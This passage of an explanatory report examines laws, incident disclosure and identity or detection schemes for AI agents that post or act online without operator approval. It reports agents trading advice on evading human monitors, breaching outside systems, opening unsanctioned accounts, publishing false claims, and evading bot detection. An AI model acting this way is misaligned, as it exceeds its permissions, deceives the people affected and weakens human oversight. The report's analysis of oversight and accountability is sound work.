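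The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule, which took effect in April 2024, prohibits posing as a business or government body in commerce. The original rule covers a fake shop or tax office but would not cover a copy of Shambaugh's voice, because it does not protect private individuals. The commission proposed extending it to them. For civil penalties, the commission must also show that the offender knew, or should have known, that the conduct broke the rule, which again makes penalties harder to obtain against an operator who never saw the message.

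China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on more parties. Companies that generate content must add labels people can see or hear, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Users who post such content must declare it. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn readers when a post is, or appears to be, AI-made. The platforms' duty is the most useful for unprompted posts, because it applies even when the operator isn't watching the system. But it depends on detection, and plain text usually loses its metadata when copied from one program to another.

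### Whether labels change what people believe

Accurately labelling a message as AI-written can leave its effect unchanged. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how much participants' opinions moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

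Altay and Gilardi (2024) found a different result for headlines in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, which tested 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered both belief and willingness to share, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label reading "false". Readers can weigh the reasons in an argument but have little to judge a headline by except its source, which may explain why the two studies differ.

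A bigger worry is that labelling some fakes may make people trust the unlabelled ones more. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), participants were willing to share 29.8 per cent of false headlines when no headlines carried warnings. When some false headlines carried a warning, participants were willing to share 16.1 per cent of those, but 36.2 per cent of the false headlines without one. People apparently took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline.

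These figures allow a rough calculation. If a share *s* of false headlines carries a warning, average willingness to share them is

16.1*s* + 36.2(1 − *s*)

This drops below the original 29.8 per cent only when *s* is above about 0.32, so on these numbers, warning about fewer than about a third of the fakes would do more harm than good. The calculation assumes that the extra trust in unmarked headlines stays the same however rare warnings are, but that trust probably shrinks when people seldom see a warning. The warnings also concerned whether headlines were false, not whether AI had made them. Article 50 could still produce a similar effect, because law-abiding companies will label their videos and swindlers will not.

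Labels also show moderators which accounts to examine and the target of an attack that there may be an operator to look for.

### When a company must report an incident

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The accompanying code of practice sets specific time limits, which Nolan gives as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents.

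The Act defines a serious incident by its result:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Most unsanctioned posts do none of these things. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) places the German wiki case below the threshold. The Philadelphia tip harmed nobody, because the site treated it as spam. Damage to a reputation is not on the list. The 53 images that OpenAI's agents posted could qualify if they showed identifiable people, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. OpenAI has not disclosed whether they did.

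The law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require reporting, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four categories of incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

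The wiki comes closest to fitting this fourth category, because its agents traded advice on avoiding human monitors and OpenAI had not set out to provoke that. But OpenAI could reply that sharing answers to research questions hardly raises the risk of a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. He is probably right, although one could argue that the fourth category covers the wiki. New York's RAISE Act also requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

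None of these duties applies to a hobbyist who runs an agent on somebody else's model. They require companies to report incidents to an authority, but not to tell a wiki's moderator or a person whom an agent has attacked.

### Two disclosures

| Event | German wiki | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act | 11 May to 2 July | 18 July |
| Company becomes aware | OpenAI gave no date; visitors from its network appeared on 21 June | 28 September |
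| Company informs an authority | Disputed | 7 October, to the police |
| Public finds out | 4 September, from outside researchers and Reuters | October, from the police |

EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* gives the wiki's dates of activity. If the visitors in June were OpenAI staff investigating the posts, 75 days passed before outsiders made the matter public. OpenAI acknowledged it the next day.

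Anthropic took 72 days to notice what its model had sent and nine more to tell the police. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic stopped the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. The nine days would have met a 15-day limit that began at discovery, but the police called the delay unacceptable because they counted from July. A reporting deadline would have forced OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident sooner, provided the incident qualified. It would not have shortened the 72 days Anthropic took to notice, which would require checking the logs of agents that can write to real websites.

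Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the European Commission. Nolan writes that on 7 September the Commission confirmed receiving a report about it. Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. EFE quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirming "an incident report" from OpenAI, but the quoted words don't name the incident, and he declined to say when the report arrived. He may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, accepts that the company filed a report but questions whether it had to.

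In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public store of software. The Commission told Euractiv that it had received no formal report of this. OpenAI maintained that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks, and could not confirm researchers' allegation that the agents had looked for a security flaw to exploit.

### OpenAI's defence and its framework

OpenAI gave several reasons for its silence about the wiki. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company argued that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. It also pointed out that the industry had no standard for disclosing such activity. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*, OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" and promised a framework within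 weeks.

The point about standards is true of incidents below the legal thresholds, but it does not explain much, because a company does not need an industry standard to email the owner of a website that its agents have filled with thousands of pages. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but the employees' allegation was about executives.

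The framework followed on 16 September. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks, described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | None |

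OpenAI published six incident reports, three of which involved agents putting material online. In October 2025, a model that had to cite a source uploaded its own file to a hosting service and tried to cite that. In April 2026, agents that were supposed to work only with local files put them on the public internet to share them. Other agents used a software repository as a message board. OpenAI published the first of these cases about eleven months after it happened. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

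More disclosures came quickly. On 25 September OpenAI revealed the 53 posted images, and Constantin reports that the company had notified dozens of third parties whose sites its models might have harmed or disrupted. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the review had been slower than the company wanted. This is progress compared with the summer, when outsiders had to find the wiki.

The framework's weakness is its third track. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* reports that OpenAI told Reuters the Hugging Face breach would have gone on this track, which is for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties. The wiki case also involved a third party. The deadlines may therefore not apply to the kind of case that led OpenAI to write the framework. Complex investigations take time, but a company can warn an affected website on the first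 day and explain the causes later. OpenAI's technical staff also decide what to publish, and nobody outside the company can appeal their decisions.

### The argument for mandatory rules

Johnston wants legislators to widen the existing laws so that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company causes it. The experience of two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, supports his argument. After the Hugging Face breach, they asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened.

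Outside investigations cannot easily replace a legal duty to report incidents. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups such as METR, which examined the Hugging Face breach, depend on the company for access and want to stay on good terms with it. A regulator that could demand records would not depend on the company's goodwill.

The objections to a wide reporting duty are mainly practical. Agents do unintended things constantly, and a law that required a report of each one would make the serious cases hard to find. Companies might also look less hard for incidents if finding one started a reporting deadline. A threshold based on harm avoids both problems but excludes near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm. The Philadelphia tip counts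 under that definition, since only a spam filter kept a false statement about a killing from reaching investigators. A workable rule could require reports when an agent has sent outsiders something its operator did not approve, and let companies group the trivial cases together.

The existing European law may soon get its first serious test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. The proceedings would concern the hacking of outside organisations, not what agents published. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the research exemption by treating the breaches as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The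 same theory could cover agents that post to public websites during training, whether or not any single post was serious enough to report. The Commission has so far confirmed only that it has asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies.

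## Proposals for proving who sent a message and who allowed it

An agent can leave off a label or copy somebody else's name, but it cannot easily forge a digital signature. To sign messages, a sender creates two linked numbers called keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. A program combines the private key with the exact text of a message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if even one word has been changed.

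A valid signature proves that somebody holding the private key signed the message. It doesn't prove who signed it, so most proposals add a register that links each public key to an agent, a person or both. One researcher fooled the agent Ash by copying its owner's display name on Discord. Signatures would have stopped this, because copying the name would not have given the researcher the owner's private key.

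### Impersonation and authorisation in symbols

Ramil and colleagues give each agent an identifier derived from its public key and record it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed. Let check(*v*, σ) be true when the signature σ fits the public key registered for the identifier *v*, and let holder(*v*) be the agent that registered *v*. With the paper's function names simplified, an agent *X* commits impersonation under this condition:

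Impersonates(*X*, *v*, σ) ⇔ check(*v*, σ) = true ∧ holder(*v*) ≠ *X*

Under this definition, *X* presents a validly signed identifier that belongs to somebody else. Ramil and colleagues prove that an attacker without the private key has a negligible chance of doing this, provided that nobody can forge signatures. The proof does not cover an attacker who steals the key. The definition also excludes unregistered names, such as "Dana".

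Their definition of authorisation uses two lists. Own records which user owns which agent. Del records each permission a user *u* has granted to an agent *X*, with the kind of action *p*, a start time *t*₁ and an end time *t*₂. At time *t*,

Authorised(*u*, *X*, *p*, *t*) ⇔ (*u*, *X*) ∈ Own ∧ ∃*t*₁, *t*₂ [(*u*, *X*, *p*, *t*₁, *t*₂) ∈ Del ∧ *t*₁ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₂] ∧ ¬Revoked(*u*, *X*, *p*, *t*)

The agent therefore has authority to act if the user owns the agent, has given it permission for a period that includes the present, and has not revoked that permission. For example, if the owner of the bicycle shop lets the agent reply to customers from 09:00 to 17:00 but revokes the permission at 14:00, the agent has no authority to reply after 14:00.

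| Action | Owner owns the agent | Owner granted this permission | Time falls within the period | Permission still stands | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply at 13:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reply at 15:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Public video at 13:00 | Yes | No | – | – | No |

Revocation on a blockchain takes time to take effect. In an example by Ramil and colleagues, the ledger adds a block of entries every 12 seconds and needs about 20 blocks, or four minutes, to make an entry final. They therefore delay important actions by 64 blocks, about 13 minutes. Under this rule, a post that the shop's agent queued at 13:55 would go out at about 14:08. A revocation at 14:00 would become final at about 14:04 and stop the post, but one at 14:05 would become final at about 14:09, after the post had gone out.

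### Permission to post is not approval of the words

The reply at 13:00 passes the test regardless of its content, because the owner allowed replies and the model chose the words. The agent could tell a customer that a person checks every answer, and the record would still show a valid permission.

The reply at 15:00 fails the test, but an agent that has the shop's password can post it anyway, without a signature. Ramil and colleagues prove that no unauthorised action gets through in a digital wallet whose program checks the permission before every transaction, where the agent has no other way to spend the money. Most websites, by contrast, accept unsigned posts. A website that required signatures from agents would still have to accept unsigned posts from people, and an agent that didn't sign would look like a person.

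Signed records prevent an owner from later denying that they granted a permission, but they do not make anybody pay. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that if the owner uses a pseudonym, the system can take only money the owner locked up in advance, and anything more depends on the courts.

### Identifiers for agents and for AI authors

A thief who copies an agent's private key can run a completely different program and sign its output as the agent's. To prevent this, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, build the identifier from the program itself. They take a hash of the code, which is a short string that changes if anyone changes the code, and combine it with a hash of the settings, the user's ID and a name. The agent then has to prove three things:

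1. The person operating it is its owner. A camera compares the operator's face with a stored template.
2. Its settings match the hash on the blockchain.
3. In each exchange, it ran the registered code, the model's answer really came from the model provider's server, and the proof of the previous exchange was valid.

The prototype uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a checker confirm that a computation was correct without seeing the private data in it, such as the owner's face. On an Apple M1 computer, it needed 15 seconds to prove the face match, 31 for the settings and 38 to 40 for each exchange. Proving a conversation of three exchanges therefore took about 2 minutes 43 seconds, which is slow for a customer waiting in a chat window but tolerable before an agent publishes a video. Checking any one proof took less than a tenth of a second.

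This could have helped MJ Rathbun's operator, who could not tell when "Don't stand down" had entered the agent's personality file. If the hashed settings had included that file, the agent would have failed its checks after any edit until the operator registered the new version. But an operator who tells an agent not to ask questions might register each new version without reading it. The proofs also cover only the program around the model, so they can show that the program passed on the model's words faithfully, but not that those words are true.

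*AICID* applies the same idea to research papers, with much simpler technology. It proposes a public identifier for each AI author, tied to the ORCID of at least one human. An ORCID is the 16-character identifier that researchers already use. The operator must log in with one to create the AI's identifier, and the record lists the model, version and date. A journal could then reject AI submissions automatically or find the responsible person when a paper contains invented data.

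AICID exists only as an early prototype, and it depends on operators declaring their AI authors. A paper submitted without an AICID still looks like a human's. The link to a human may also be weak, because ORCID accepts a confirmed email address as verification and many agents have one. *AICID* notes that AI identities have registered with older identifier systems meant for people. Operators also decide whether a new model needs a new identifier, so one AICID could cover several models in succession.

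### Delegation tokens for websites

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose that agents identify themselves to websites, much as browsers do. With each request, an agent would send its name and version, whom it represents, its purpose and a delegation token. The user would create the token by logging in to the website and authorising the agent. The token would record which agent may use it, what the agent may use it for and when it expires. The user could revoke it. A signature on the agent's name, which the website would check against a public register, would make the name harder to fake.

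Bandara and colleagues designed the system mainly to let a subscriber's agent read articles the subscriber has paid for. Their list of purposes contains personal use, search, training, commercial use and research, but not publishing. A forum that wanted to know whether a user had allowed an agent to post would need to add that purpose, and probably separate ones for replying to a message and starting a new thread.

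Web Bot Auth is an existing, simpler form of signed request. An agent signs each request, and the website checks the signature against a registered public key. Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, recognises agents that sign requests this way. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for setting the terms on which agents use a website, cites the Web Bot Auth specifications as drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards.

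Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could check, and six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Agents' links to their tools are no better protected. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to outside tools. The analysis found that 53 per cent relied on fixed keys or tokens, which work for anyone who copies them, and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, the usual standard for granting limited access.

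A genuine signature doesn't prove that a language model took part, because an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent's identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that anyone who has a copy of an agent and its key can run it, and that cryptography cannot distinguish the copies. Both Ganesan and Lin et al. try to prevent this. Ganesan's approach keeps the key inside a chip that will not release it.

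### Approval before posting

When a person approves each message, their permission covers its specific words. Ganesan's design keeps all keys in a separate program that the model cannot read. The owner first signs a mandate, which lists the services the agent may use, the actions it may take and those that need fresh approval. When the agent attempts an action that needs fresh approval, the program sends a description of it to the owner's phone. The owner approves it with a passkey, the fingerprint or face login that many websites now accept. The agent cannot reuse that approval for another action.

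Each signed request has two flags. One shows that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the other shows that a person approved this specific action. A website could display which flags are set, which would tell the shop's customers far more than an "AI" label. The second flag would not be set on Friday's video, because the owner did not approve it.

This only works if the approval covers the content. Ganesan's program signs "the action being authorized" and shows the owner a summary. If the action is just "post a video to the shop's page", the owner has approved posting the video but not the promise in it. The signed data would have to include a hash of the finished file, and the phone would have to play that file to the owner.

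If the shop really does answer 412 questions a week, as its agent claimed, and the owner spends 30 seconds on each reply, approving every reply would take nearly three and a half hours a week. A customer who writes at three in the morning would also have to wait until the owner wakes up. Requiring approval only for announcements, recordings and videos would have meant three approvals that week, and would have given the owner a chance to stop all three bad messages. It would not catch a false statement in an ordinary reply, but this seems a good trade-off for a small shop, since a false reply reaches one customer and the owner can correct it.

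Real owners may also approve without reading, unlike the simulated user in the experiment by Wang, Alam and colleagues. Ganesan accepts that approval fatigue is a risk and that only studies of real users can measure it. Nobody has run such a study on this design because Ganesan has not built it.

Because the model never sees a password, it can't post unsigned messages from the owner's accounts. But it might open a new account, as Mythos 5 did on GitHub, and publish from there. The mandate would not mention that account, so the operator would also have to block sign-up pages.

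### Provenance data and watermarks

For audio and video, the best-known standard for provenance data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera, editing program or AI tool attaches a signed statement of where the file came from and what has happened to it since. The statement includes a hash of the content, so the check fails if someone attaches the statement to a different video. However, the statement is easy to remove by filming the screen or uploading the file to an app that strips extra data.

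A watermark is a faint pattern in the sound or picture itself, so it can survive copying that removes attached data. In a simple version, a secret key selects 10,000 places in a file and a direction for each, and the AI tool nudges the sound or brightness there slightly up or down. A detector with the same key counts how many places lean in the chosen direction. In an unmarked file, about 5,000 will do so by chance, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. A count of 5,300 is six standard deviations above that, which would almost never happen by chance. Compressing, cropping or re-recording the file pushes the count back towards 5,000, and someone can do any of these deliberately to try to remove the mark.

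Neither method would have shown whether Friday's video was allowed, because neither records the owner's ban. A provenance statement could accurately record that a particular video service made the video for the shop's account at a particular time, and a watermark could confirm which service it was. These methods would help more if someone outside the shop had faked the video, because the shop could point out that its real videos carry its signature. But customers would have to know that the shop signs its videos, and a missing signature means little while most genuine recordings are unsigned. The EU's labelling rules make machine-readable marks more common, but someone who runs an open model at home can leave them out.

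Bandara and colleagues want to extend provenance records to show, on a four-level scale, how closely a person supervised the content. This would address approval directly. A signature can prove who declared the level, but not that the person reviewed the content.

### Recognising agents that do not sign

Websites can also look for agents that do not identify themselves. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) recorded technical traces of 1,383 visits to test websites by six AI agents, several ordinary automation programs and the researchers themselves. They deliberately ignored how visitors behaved. They then used a classifier to try to identify whether a person or a tool had made each visit, and which tool it was.

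| Evidence the classifier used | Visits it identified correctly |
|---|---|
| How the software opens an encrypted connection | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| Both of these | 81% |
| Properties of the browser | 93% |
| All of them | 99% |

Browser properties include the screen size and the number of processor cores. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1,280 by 960 pixels. Some agents offer stealth modes to avoid detection, but these often made the agents easier to spot because the altered properties contradicted one another.

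The existing defences did much worse than the classifier. OpenClaw got past every one that Fayolle and colleagues tried, including puzzles meant to keep out machines. The classifier would probably score below 99 per cent on a real website, because the human visits in the study came from the researchers' own two Linux computers and the classifier was tested only on tools it had been trained on.

An agent's behaviour can also help identify it. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded the typing, scrolling and mouse movements of seven agents and 56 students on three tasks, one of which was to read a forum thread and write a long reply. A classifier using only this behaviour made almost no mistakes, while one using only browser properties often confused three of the agents. Some agents paste whole paragraphs. Manus, an agent from Meta, types with about 1.4 milliseconds between keys,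 far faster than any student. Cloudflare's detection, tested on the same seven agents, caught one.

These habits would be easy to change. When the forum task told agents to type instead of pasting, Claude switched to typing, though at an inhuman speed. A developer could add realistic pauses. Many agents also post through a programming interface, as on Moltbook, without typing or scrolling, which leaves little to study except the time between posts.

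*AI Identity* argues that behaviour cannot identify an agent, because the same prompt can lead to different actions each time. The results of *FP-Agent* contradict this less than they seem to, because what stays constant is the way a product controls a browser, whatever the model writes. A forum could therefore learn that Claude typed a reply, but not whose Claude it was or whether its operator had approved the post.

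Ramil and colleagues use an agent's behaviour to detect whether someone has swapped the model behind a valid identifier. In their example, an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the system raises an alarm when a response time differs from the norm by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers the alarm. A substitute model that responds in 230 milliseconds would pass, and a slow network could cause a false alarm.

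### Privacy, anonymous speech and who issues identities

If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, websites can combine their records of it. Ganesan concedes that proof of a particular chip can link an agent's visits to different services, and suggests sending only a general security level, which partly helps. Lin and colleagues hide the user's legal name, but their system publishes a list of all the agents bound to each user. If one agent reveals its owner's identity, the list shows which other agents that person owns.

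The objection about anonymous speech is more serious. A person who criticises an employer or a government may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and may want an agent's help with writing or posting. A rule that every agent must name its operator would expose that person, while the people behind a campaign like the Iranian one could register under false names. Bandara and colleagues reply that websites rarely need a name. They propose letting an agent declare that it represents an anonymous user, and say it should then get the same access as an anonymous person.

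That answer suits reading better than publishing. Shambaugh needed a way to reach whoever ran MJ Rathbun. The approach of Lin and colleagues offers a compromise. An approved institution checks that the user is a real person, and readers see only proof of the check. If the institution keeps its records, a court could order it to name the user after somebody shows a good claim, much as courts already do with anonymous accounts. Anonymous critics would then depend on the institution and the court, which is acceptable where courts protect such critics but dangerous where the government they criticise controls the courts.

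*AICID* proposes that a nonprofit run the register, funded by membership fees and with publishers, universities and AI developers on its board. Leaving the job to companies would be quicker, since Cloudflare already decides which agents to recognise. But Fayolle and colleagues report that 22.7 per cent of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, so an agent it refused could lose access to a large part of the web. Common standards with several competing registers would reduce any one company's power, provided websites accept more than one register.

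Ramil and colleagues avoid a gatekeeper by letting anyone register on a blockchain. They argue that a central office could not keep up with agents that can be copied and deleted at machine speed. Their proof against impersonation does not stop one person from registering a thousand new agents, so they rely on registration fees to discourage that. A fee high enough to deter a well-funded influence campaign would also shut out most hobbyists. With a low fee, an identifier shows that the same key signed two messages but gives almost no information about who holds the key.
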